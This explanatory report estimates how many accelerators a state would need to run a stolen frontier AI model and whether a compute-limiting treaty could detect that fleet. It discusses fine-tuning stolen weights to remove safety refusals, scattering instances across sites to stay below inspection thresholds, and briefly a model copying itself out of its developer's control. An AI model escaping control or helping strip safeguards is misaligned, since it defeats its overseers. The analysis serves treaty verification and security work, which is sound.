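# How much computing power a state would need to use a stolen frontier AI model, and whether a treaty could detect it

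## What does a thief still need after stealing a model's weights?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how and in what order to use them in calculations. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce the weights through training, in which a program adjusts billions or trillions of them in small steps until the model predicts text well, and then until it carries out tasks well. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model on suitable machines without the developer's consent or knowledge.

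A state that steals a frontier model's weights skips the most expensive step in making one, but it still needs specialised chips to run the model. The number of chips determines how much the state can do with its copy and whether counting computing hardware under a treaty could reveal that the model is in use.

### Training and inference

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and normally generates them one at a time, with a new round of calculation for each. Inference runs on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line that perform the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. While the model runs, its weights are held in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to each chip. A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so operators spread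 it over several chips.

An instance is one loaded copy of the model, and it can serve many requests at the same time. An agent is a model working through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One instance can run many agents, so thousands of agents do not necessarily require thousands of chips.

Developers pay for training once and for inference at every use. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference below half a cent per thousand tokens, without separating tokens read from tokens written. These figures are now out of date, but they show how much use it takes for inference to cost as much as training. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens. One person asking questions would never use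 that many, but a government running large numbers of agents day and night might, and inference would then be its main expense.

### What the weights file reveals

RAND listed only two things that someone with stolen weights still needs: computing power for inference and the model's architecture. It added that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

A weights file is a list of tensors, which are blocks of numbers with fixed dimensions, and an engineer can learn a good deal about the model's architecture from the dimensions alone. The block that converts tokens into numbers has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and its other dimension is the model's internal width. Counting the repeated groups of blocks gives the number of layers. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights (the active parameters) for any one token, and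 an engineer can also work out the number of experts from the blocks. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an undated forum discussion, suggests that the file would also include a useful name for each tensor and, in some formats, explicit architectural details.

Other settings are hard or impossible to infer from the dimensions. These include the activation function (a simple formula that the model applies between blocks), the number of experts used for each token, and how the model tracks word order. The tokenizer, a table matching token numbers to pieces of text, is usually stored in a separate file. A thief can recover some of this by running the model with each candidate setting and keeping whichever produces sensible text. One contributor thought this would be quick for a standard activation function, but doubted that brute force could reconstruct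 a whole frontier model.

Another contributor put the effort anywhere between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how many new features the architecture has. The contributor noted that Google's open model Gemma took real work to get running properly, even with a published description and a faulty implementation to start from. The range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. It also assumes the thief gets only the tensors, which the contributors themselves found unrealistic, since anyone who can take the weights can probably take some of the code too. RAND's reasoning also suggests that the architecture is easier to steal than the weights, because it is far less information, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. Lacking the architecture seems likely to delay a capable state, but probably not for long.

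The weights reveal much less about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the training data included the developer's internal documents, in which case a thief could ask the model about them. So stealing a working model doesn't give the thief the ability to make the next one.

### Software, engineers, chips and power

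The thief also needs serving software, which loads the weights across several accelerators, groups incoming requests and returns the output. Good open-source versions, such as vLLM and SGLang, are free. The thief has to adapt them to the stolen model, which takes more work if the architecture is unusual or if the thief's chips differ from those the developer used. A poorly adapted version can usually still run the model, but it lowers throughput, the number of tokens each chip processes per second, so the thief needs more chips for the same work.

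Engineers who can do this are scarce in some countries, but any state whose companies already serve large open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) has them. The same engineers could fine-tune the stolen model, or train it a little further, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This takes a tiny fraction of the original training effort.

These are all one-time requirements, but the state needs more chips, and more electricity to run them, with every additional task it wants done. Chips and electricity are also the only items on the list that are physical, bulky and countable.

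### Why a state would steal weights

In a self-described hastily written post, Banerjee lists motives for theft that require very different amounts of hardware. Selling the weights to another government requires almost none. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but then doubts the figure, partly because open-weight models may trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Publishing the weights requires no chips, but it appeals more to ideologues than to states, which would face diplomatic consequences once the theft became known. The developer could prove the model was its own if it had trained the model to give a recognisable response to a secret passphrase.

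Running a public service on the stolen model would take a great many chips, and Banerjee expects it to lose money, because a state such as Russia lacks the hardware and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. (Banerjee also lists a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, which is a different problem from state theft.)

The remaining option is for the state to use the model privately. Banerjee gives mass surveillance and weapons development as examples, both using a model with its safety training removed, and considers a model that its developer has not yet released especially valuable. If such a model made AI research five times faster, which is Banerjee's hypothetical figure, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own programme by as much. The objection about open-weight models is much weaker in this case, because a secret model could be much more than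 a couple of months ahead of public ones.

Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive by comparison as stricter customer checks and defences against copying make every legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document of that name.

### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might never find out.

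Weights have also leaked in other ways. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Intruders have also gained access to other things developers wanted to protect. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, for roughly two weeks. They could send it prompts but did not get the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

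The best-documented campaigns involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, rather than theft of weights. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of systematically distilling American models since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly drew billions of tokens out of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. They got in through fraudulent accounts and chains of proxies, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations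 as an attack on China's development in AI.

Distillation, which headlines often call theft, differs from stealing weights in a way that matters for a treaty. A distiller gets only text and must still train its own model on it, using its own chips. The resulting model imitates the original imperfectly. A limit on training can therefore partly constrain distillation, but not a thief who holds the original weights.

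A state could probably steal the weights, if the reported assessments are right. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that places both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of weight security. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers backed by governments. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic conceded in its own August document that its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

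The companies are worried about spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic, in a filing with the US financial regulator, warned of job applicants with false identities. Anthropic also caps the rate at which data can leave its systems. At 100 megabits per second, a thief would need nearly two days to copy out two terabytes of weights, which would give defenders time to notice. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the cap would be enough.

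### How theft gets around a limit on training

No treaty limiting AI computing power is in force. The usual design relies on advanced chips being physical objects that come from few factories, and on frontier training needing a great many of them working together for weeks or months. States would register every site that holds more than a set amount of hardware, the declaration threshold, and would let inspectors or monitoring equipment check that nobody there was training a model beyond an agreed limit. A state that steals a model escapes this limit because the training has already happened in someone else's data centre, perhaps before the treaty existed, so inspectors have no forbidden training run to find. The state still needs a fleet, meaning all the accelerators on which it runs its copy. A fleet is easier to scatter than a training run because separate instances can work in separate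 buildings with little need to exchange data. Whether the treaty would detect the fleet depends on how big it has to be.

### Strategic scale

That size depends on what the state wants. Strategic scale here means sustained use large enough to change what a state can do in war, cyber operations or research. Anthropic describes something close to this in its position on open-weight models, where it suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army, for drones, and its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance and repression. They could use a stolen model for the same purposes.

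Someone seeking help with a biological weapon may need only a few answers from a stolen model, though people disagree about how few. For eleven months, until April 2026, about 50,000 outside workers used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. According to the security blog's summary, the company thinks little harm resulted, partly on the grounds that serious help towards such a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained use is riskier but objects that a weapons maker may be stuck on a single problem, which one conversation could solve. The objection is a good one, and a treaty of this kind could not prevent either sort of use. Even weeks of questions from one person occupy a small share of one instance, far below any threshold that an inspector could enforce. Only sustained use on a large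 scale requires a fleet big enough to be worth looking for.

The capacity of a fleet of different chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, taken as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The unit ignores memory, although chips of equal speed can have quite different amounts of it (an H100 has 80 GB). Estimating the fleet needed to use a stolen model involves multiplying several uncertain inputs, so a coarse scale of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents suits the estimates best. Ten H100s fill slightly more than one standard server of eight, and at 700 watts per chip they draw about as much power as a home car charger. A fleet of 100,000 fills 12,500 such servers and draws 70 megawatts, excluding cooling.

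## How many accelerators does it take to hold one running copy?

The smallest fleet that can use a stolen model is a single instance, and its size depends mainly on memory. A chip reads the weights again for every round of calculation, so keeping them anywhere slower than accelerator memory slows down every token. The memory an instance needs is

memory = (total parameters × bytes per parameter) + KV cache

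A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights file. The KV cache is the working memory the model keeps for each conversation.

### All the experts have to be loaded

The formula uses total parameters, even for a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of them idle on any one token. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (3%) are active for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model has 61 layers with 384 experts each. For each token, a layer selects 6 of its experts and also runs one shared expert.

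An operator can't load only the 3%, because the next token uses different experts. An instance also processes many requests at once. If the choice of experts were random, 300 simultaneous requests would use about 99% of the experts in every layer in every round. The cloud company Spheron warns that loading experts only when a token needs them causes long delays. The operator therefore needs enough chips to hold all the parameters before producing any tokens, even though the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters.

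### How far the weights can shrink

The memory each parameter takes up depends on its precision, the number of bits used to store it. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, a common format for training, one byte at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore cuts the memory for the weights by three quarters, but it could make the model worse, because each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values multiplied by a scaling factor that a small block of neighbouring weights shares.

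Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits seems to do little damage if the developer plans for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes rounding the expert weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. Nvidia (2026) made a 4-bit version of the August release and compared it with the original, which Nvidia labels 8-bit, on six benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored slightly higher on three and slightly lower on three. It scored 88.4% against the original's 88.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50.7% against 51.4% on a hard test of command-line work. Most of these scores come from single runs, so differences this small are probably noise.

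DeepSeek's original already stores its experts at 4 bits, so Nvidia's test mostly shows that also doing the experts' arithmetic at 4 bits loses almost no accuracy. The test provides little evidence about a model that its developer trained at 16 bits and never prepared for rounding. A thief who stole such a model could round it to 4 bits and accept some loss of accuracy, or retrain it briefly to recover. The thief might instead steal a version that the developer had already compressed for its own servers. The estimates below treat 4 to 8 bits as the likely range and 16 bits as the worst case.

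### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a measured case

At exactly 4 bits, 1.6 trillion parameters would take 800 GB. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the published file as 865 GB. The specifications explain most of the difference. The experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the parameters, and their scaling factors add roughly 50 GB. Most of the remaining parameters are at 8 bits. The file averages 0.54 bytes per parameter. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) gives 893 GB for the August version. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the deployment guide for the vLLM serving software, gives about 960 GB without explaining the higher figure.

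A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which is too little by any of these figures. The weights alone would fill 11 or 12 H100s. Operators normally add chips in whole servers, so in practice the minimum is two servers with 16 H100s. Together they have 1,280 GB, which one proposed treaty uses as a limit.

Newer chips have more memory, so one server is enough. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves about 250 GB for the cache, according to Spheron. vLLM's guide confirms that this setup works, but it caps each conversation at 800,000 tokens instead of the model's full million. The guide also lists eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as options. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, by the developers of vLLM's rival SGLang, reports running the model on eight B200s. The four GB200s on a single tray are not enough.

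The H100-equivalent ignores memory, so these set-ups have different counts on the common scale. An H200 does the same arithmetic as an H100, so eight H200s count as 8 H100-equivalents, while the H100 set-up that does the same job counts as 16. A B200 or B300 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so eight count as about 18. All three counts are closest to the 10 mark on the scale. But under a limit on arithmetic, a state that can choose its chips can hold more copies by picking those with the most memory.

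### The KV cache

A model uses every earlier token in the conversation to produce the next one. It stores intermediate numbers (called keys and values) for each token, because recalculating them every time would be very slow. The memory this takes grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations in progress.

The baseline in *DeepSeek-V4* is a common design that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. With 61 layers, that is about 250 KB per token, so a conversation of a million tokens would take 250 GB, which is all the spare memory on eight H200s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses its cache to about 2% of this baseline, or 5 GB for the same conversation, mainly by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history needs about 25 GB under the common design and 0.5 GB under DeepSeek's, so 250 GB would hold 10 such agents under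 the first and 500 under the second. The real number would be lower on the set-up in vLLM's guide, which uses part of the spare memory to keep a copy of the non-expert weights on every chip.

In September 2026, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a paper on compressing the cache further. Closed developers have the same incentive, but they keep their cache designs secret. That leaves a gap in the estimate for a stolen model, because once the weights fit in memory, the cache can limit how many agents the instance runs.

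### How large are closed frontier models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their frontier models. Estimates based on a model's price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates size roughly from the number of obscure facts a model can recall, since the model has to store them in its parameters. Li put 1,400 factual questions, graded by obscurity, to 93 open-weight models of known size and fitted a line to the results. Total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did, which makes the method useful here because the memory needed to hold a model depends on the total.

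In the current version of the paper, Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, GPT-5.5 Pro 5.3 trillion and Claude Fable 5 3.5 trillion. The 90% range extends about a factor of three in each direction, which for GPT-5.5 means about 1.6 to 14 trillion. For models that often decline to answer, Li treats the estimates as lower bounds.

Even that range may be too narrow, because the test's estimates depend heavily on how it is scored. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two main problems. The code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. This made small models, which often guess wrongly, look better than they were, so each further gain in accuracy seemed to require far more parameters than it did. Also, 131 of the questions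 were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After fixing both problems, they got 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, but they did not trust these numbers either and took the gap from Li's figure as a sign that the method was fragile. Li has since changed the scoring and dropped doubtful questions, which roughly halved the GPT-5.5 estimate to 4.7 trillion.

The other estimates are guesses. In the forum discussion *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China*, one commenter assumes that the largest model of 2026 has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and suggests it might be Anthropic's Mythos 5. Another recalls a figure of 2 trillion parameters for Claude Opus. Neither gives a source. A model's release date is a poor guide to its size, because newer models are sometimes smaller. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, while Epoch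 AI, a research group, estimated about 200 billion for its successor GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

Together, these suggest that a closed frontier model in 2026 has between 1 and 10 trillion parameters. Five trillion is a reasonable middle case, close to Li's current figures, and 10 trillion is a cautious high case.

### Two assumed cases

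The table applies the formula to both sizes and rounds up to whole servers of eight chips. It assumes that 4-bit files average 0.54 bytes per parameter, as DeepSeek's does, and that the operator leaves a quarter of the memory free for the cache, about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves on eight H200s. The memory per chip (80 GB on an H100, 288 GB on a B300) and the DeepSeek file size are published figures. The other figures are assumptions.

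| Model and precision | Weights | H100s | B300s | The same B300s in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4-bit | 0.87 TB | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 trillion, 4-bit | 2.7 TB | 48 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 trillion, 8-bit | 5 TB | 88 | 24 | 55 |
| 10 trillion, 4-bit | 5.4 TB | 96 | 32 | 73 |
| 10 trillion, 8-bit | 10 TB | 168 | 48 | 109 |
| 10 trillion, 16-bit | 20 TB | 336 | 96 | 218 |

At 4 or 8 bits, one copy of a closed frontier model probably needs 48 to 168 H100s, or 16 to 48 B300s. This is closest to 100 on the common scale. If Benjamin and Lawrence's lower figures are right, it would be closer to 10. A closed model with a large cache would need more chips than the table shows or have to run fewer agents.

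### Fast links inside an instance, slow ones between instances

The chips in an instance have to be close together. When several chips share a model, each calculates only part of every layer, and they must combine their results before the next step can begin. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token as roughly

time = (layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange) + the longer of (time to read the weights, time to do the arithmetic)

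Erdil counts about four exchanges per layer, or 244 per token for a model with 61 layers. Erdil estimates that each exchange takes about 6 microseconds among 16 chips with good links, which adds about 1.5 milliseconds per token. If the chips were in two cities and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, every token would take nearly two and a half seconds. Erdil derived this formula for models without experts. A mixture-of-experts model instead sends each token's numbers to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collects the results, but it still has to exchange data in every layer.

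The links also have to carry a lot of data. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each gigabyte per second of link capacity can support 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H100 running at its full 990 trillion operations per second would need about 160 GB per second, more than a thousand times what an ordinary gigabit office connection carries. Real instances seldom run at full speed, so they need less. DeepSeek tested its method for transferring data and calculating at the same time on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, so a state without Nvidia hardware could use it.

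Separate instances exchange almost nothing. When requests exceed what one instance can handle efficiently, Erdil advises sending the extra ones to another instance. Only text has to travel between them, and a million tokens of English come to about 4 MB. If an agent moves to another instance, that instance can rebuild the agent's cache from the text. The weights need to reach each site only once, and 865 GB fits on a single portable drive. A state could therefore put each instance in a different city and lose very little, but it could not split one instance across cities. The table therefore gives the smallest number of chips that must be kept in one place.

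### Slower ways to hold a copy

A state short of accelerators could keep the weights in ordinary server memory, which is cheap and available by the terabyte, but the model would run much more slowly. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second, so 16 of them can read all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights in about 16 milliseconds. A server with two ordinary processors reads at perhaps 0.5 to 1 TB per second and would take 50 to 100 times as long. Serving one conversation is less demanding, because the server reads only the active weights, nearly 40 GB per token. At best that takes 40 to 80 milliseconds, which is fast enough for one person to read along, but the server could not support hundreds of agents.

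Workstation graphics cards come much closer. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 1.79 TB per second, according to the blog Codersera, so 16 of them would hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro and read the weights at about half the speed of 16 H100s. They would lose more speed when exchanging data, because they do it through a computer's general-purpose expansion slots, which are much slower than the links between H100s. Gaming cards have only 24 or 32 GB each, so storing the weights alone would take roughly 30 to 40 of them. Spreading every layer over that many cards would make the slow connections an even bigger problem.

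Willison suggests that a laptop might run the model by reading only the active experts from disk. Those experts total about 13 GB per token, and a fast drive reads about 10 GB per second, so each token would take over a second unless most of them were already in memory.

Ordinary server memory works better for the cache than for the weights. DeepSeek's design reads only a small part of the cache for each token, so the rest can stay there. LMSYS reports that in tests with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two B200s, this raised throughput on long conversations by up to three times. A thief with just enough accelerators to hold the weights could use the same method to run more agents on the same hardware.

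## How much work can a given number of accelerators do?

Memory determines the smallest fleet that can run a stolen model. Above that minimum, the number of agents a fleet can support depends on its throughput. Published throughput figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two closely related Nvidia chips differ by a factor of 45, mostly because the testers counted different tokens. An analyst who mistook the larger figure for the rate of tokens written would underestimate the fleet needed by more than two steps on the common scale.

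### Prefill and decode

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the weights.

In prefill, a chip loads a block of weights from memory once and applies it to thousands of prompt tokens. Each active parameter takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does many operations for each byte it loads, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process the prompt. In decode for a single user, the chip loads the same weights but applies them to only one token. The arithmetic takes so little time that the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

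Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Prefill takes the whole rack about one millisecond of arithmetic per request. Writing the answer requires reading 500 GB of weights from memory 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds even at the rack's full speed of 576 TB per second.

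Loading the weights takes those 868 milliseconds whether the rack is handling one request or 500, because every request in progress can use the same load. Handling requests together is called batching. Each extra request adds about half a millisecond for reading its KV cache, which other requests can't share. A batch of 500 therefore takes about 1.1 seconds, so the rack does 500 times the work in 1.3 times the time. The gains stop at around 870 requests, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, they stop at 130, because the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones grows faster than the length of the prompt.

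Operators also overlap the two stages. While decode waits for memory, the idle arithmetic units can start processing the next prompts. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips.

### Erdil's equations

On a single chip there is no data to exchange, so that part of Erdil's formula for the time per token drops out. For a model without experts, what remains is

time per token = the longer of (bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

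The cost of a token in chip-seconds is this time divided by the batch size. The two terms are equal at the critical batch size:

critical batch size = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The number of parameters cancels out. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.3 TB per second, so its critical batch size at 8 bits is about 300. Adding requests up to that number barely slows the others, but beyond it each extra request slows all of them without increasing the total number of tokens produced per second.

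A mixture-of-experts model has a much higher critical batch size than a dense model, because with a large batch the chips must read nearly all the experts but do arithmetic for each request using only the experts active for it. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the precision of its published file, gives about 5,000 requests on H100s. An eight-chip server will rarely have enough memory for that many conversations at once, so memory bandwidth usually limits its decoding speed and some of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

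When an AI model runs on several chips, the time they spend exchanging data also counts, and Erdil's full model adds about 4 microseconds to launch each step of the calculation. The volume of data exchanged grows with the batch, so batching does not reduce the amount exchanged for each user. To serve each user faster, an operator has to shrink the batch, spread the AI model over more chips, or both, and each of these wastes capacity.

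How much capacity fast service wastes depends heavily on the network. In a simplified version of Erdil's model with unlimited network bandwidth, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil considers that unrealistic, and the trade-off is much steeper in the full model. There, an efficient set-up for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter predecessor of V4, uses 54 H100s to handle 247 requests at 116 tokens per second each, or about 530 written tokens per second per chip. The fastest set-up uses 14 H100s for a single request and reaches 215 tokens per second, or 15 per chip. The request runs not quite twice as fast, but each chip's output falls 35-fold.

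Both set-ups assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Speculative decoding helps only when the chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

### The price of speed in practice

Measurements show a similar trade-off. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut throughput per chip by a factor of 30, from about 5,900 to 200.

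The upper limit on speed depends on software as well as hardware. Memory bandwidth would in theory allow about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter Chinese model, on eight B200s. With long prompts, the best result SemiAnalysis had recorded using conventional software was 181, on newer chips. Specialised software called TileRT reached 340 on eight B200s, but it could serve only one request at a time. Most of the shortfall comes from small delays in starting each step and moving results between chips. Erdil's model also includes these delays.

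A state that wants a lot of work done but is in no hurry for each result can therefore use far fewer chips than a company whose customers expect fast responses. Agents that search for software flaws overnight can run at 30 tokens per second. A commander waiting for an answer may want 200 tokens per second, and serving many such users would take several times as many chips to produce the same amount of text.

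### What InferenceX measured

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, runs InferenceX, an open benchmark of how fast different chips and serving software run large models. The benchmark sends each system more and more simultaneous requests and records the speed per user and total throughput. According to *About InferenceX*, every result links to the public log of the run that produced it, so outsiders can check the settings.

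Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's throughput from its release in April 2026. On B200 chips running the vLLM software, at 50 tokens per second per user, throughput rose from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the first day to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. They put the power for each chip at 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads, so throughput per chip rose from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens per second on the same hardware.

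These figures almost certainly include input tokens. Shan and colleagues don't say so beside the per-megawatt numbers, but SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, which covers runs from June to 26 August, gives 1,599 tokens per second per chip at the same speed per user and lists a price of $0.30 per million total tokens. That price matches a chip that costs $1.73 an hour and processes 1,599 tokens per second. Each request in this test has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so only a ninth of the tokens are output. A B200 therefore generated about 120 output tokens per second in June and 178 in August.

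A test by the cloud company Lambda is a useful check because it reports both total and output throughput. A server with eight B200s processed 4,561 tokens per second, with about four input tokens for each output token. It generated 912 output tokens per second, or 114 per chip, and each user received 28.5 per second.

The August figure of 178 probably understates what a B200 can do. The same page lists 2,742 total tokens per second at 75 tokens per second per user, using different software. A system that can serve users at 75 can obviously satisfy users who need only 50, so the better figure for both speeds is about 305 written tokens per second. (The page also gives a best time per token of 0.0 milliseconds, which is impossible, so single entries deserve some caution.)

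Even 2,742 tokens per second uses only about 12% of a B200's rated 16-bit arithmetic capacity, so better software or larger batches could raise throughput further.

### Why agent benchmarks report much larger numbers

An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results from its tools. If the KV cache still holds that history, the chips can reuse it and process only the new tokens. But a benchmark can count every token of the history as input at each step.

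AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, replays 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeping their lengths, pauses and shared histories but replacing their contents with synthetic text. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. The benchmark measures how well the hardware serves agents and does not grade the agents' work.

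On this test, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives 71,955 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user, in runs up to 29 September. This is 45 times the August figure, but nearly all of the increase comes from counting the history. The hardware is unlikely to explain it, since the B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and similar 16-bit arithmetic. If output is one token in 321, as the median lengths suggest, each B300 generated about 224 output tokens per second. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report shorter requests in the DeepSeek runs, with medians of 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, which would give 336. Either figure could be off by a factor of two or so, because medians are a rough guide to an average.

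The table converts the results to written tokens and counts a B200 or B300 as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The throughputs were measured, while the split between input and output comes from the test design or, for AgentX, from the medians.

| Test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Speed per user | Total tokens per second per chip | Written tokens per second per chip | Written tokens per second per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
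| B200, Lambda | 28.5 | 570 | 114 | 50 |
| B200, early June | 50 | 1,085 | 120 | 52 |
| B200, by late August | 50 | 1,599 | 178 | 77 |
| B200, by late August, other software | 75 | 2,742 | 305 | 132 |
| B300, AgentX, by late September | 50 | 71,955 | 224–336 | 97–146 |

Counted this way, the results differ by at most a factor of three. A round figure of 100 written tokens per second per H100-equivalent fits them well.

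For work that is mostly reading, such as processing a stream of intercepted messages that are not in the cache, the better measure is total tokens in the tests with fresh prompts. Each H100-equivalent processed roughly 700 to 1,200 total tokens per second in those tests, or 60 to 100 million a day.

### Counting agents directly

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by counting agents. Its test, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded coding sessions and raises the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a target for speed or delay. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens, far fewer than in AgentX. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states that the test's total throughput includes input served from the cache.

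Nvidia reports that at the slowest speed target, a GB300 chip in a 72-chip rack supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 supported by an H200. Nvidia gives that target as 30 tokens per second, whereas Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists 20, but this discrepancy matters little compared with the difference between the chips.

If the GB300 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, like the B300, it still serves 25 agents per H100-equivalent, against 1.4 for the H200. The comparison favours the GB300, because Nvidia tuned that set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 set-up and warned that it might have more room for improvement. But hardware explains some of the gap. Eight H200s have little memory left for the cache once they hold the weights, and Quilici and colleagues found that they could serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro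 well only when few agents were active. A rack of 72 closely linked chips can also spread the model's experts across more chips, so each chip reads fewer weights per token.

More memory helps even among chips of the same generation. In the runs that Quilici and colleagues describe, eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and eight B200s for 22 million. The B300s served 384 agents, with 91% of the input already in accelerator memory. The B200s served 196, with 73% already there, and fetched most of the rest from slower server memory.

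If every agent on the GB300 had generated 30 tokens per second without a break, each chip would have generated 1,725 tokens per second, or 750 per H100-equivalent. Pauses while agents' tools run lower that figure, but three quarters of requests had to beat the speed target, which raises it, so a reasonable guess is about 500. The same reasoning gives at most about 40 for the H200. The central figure of 100 could therefore range from about 30 for older chips with little spare memory to about 500 for well-tuned racks of the newest chips.

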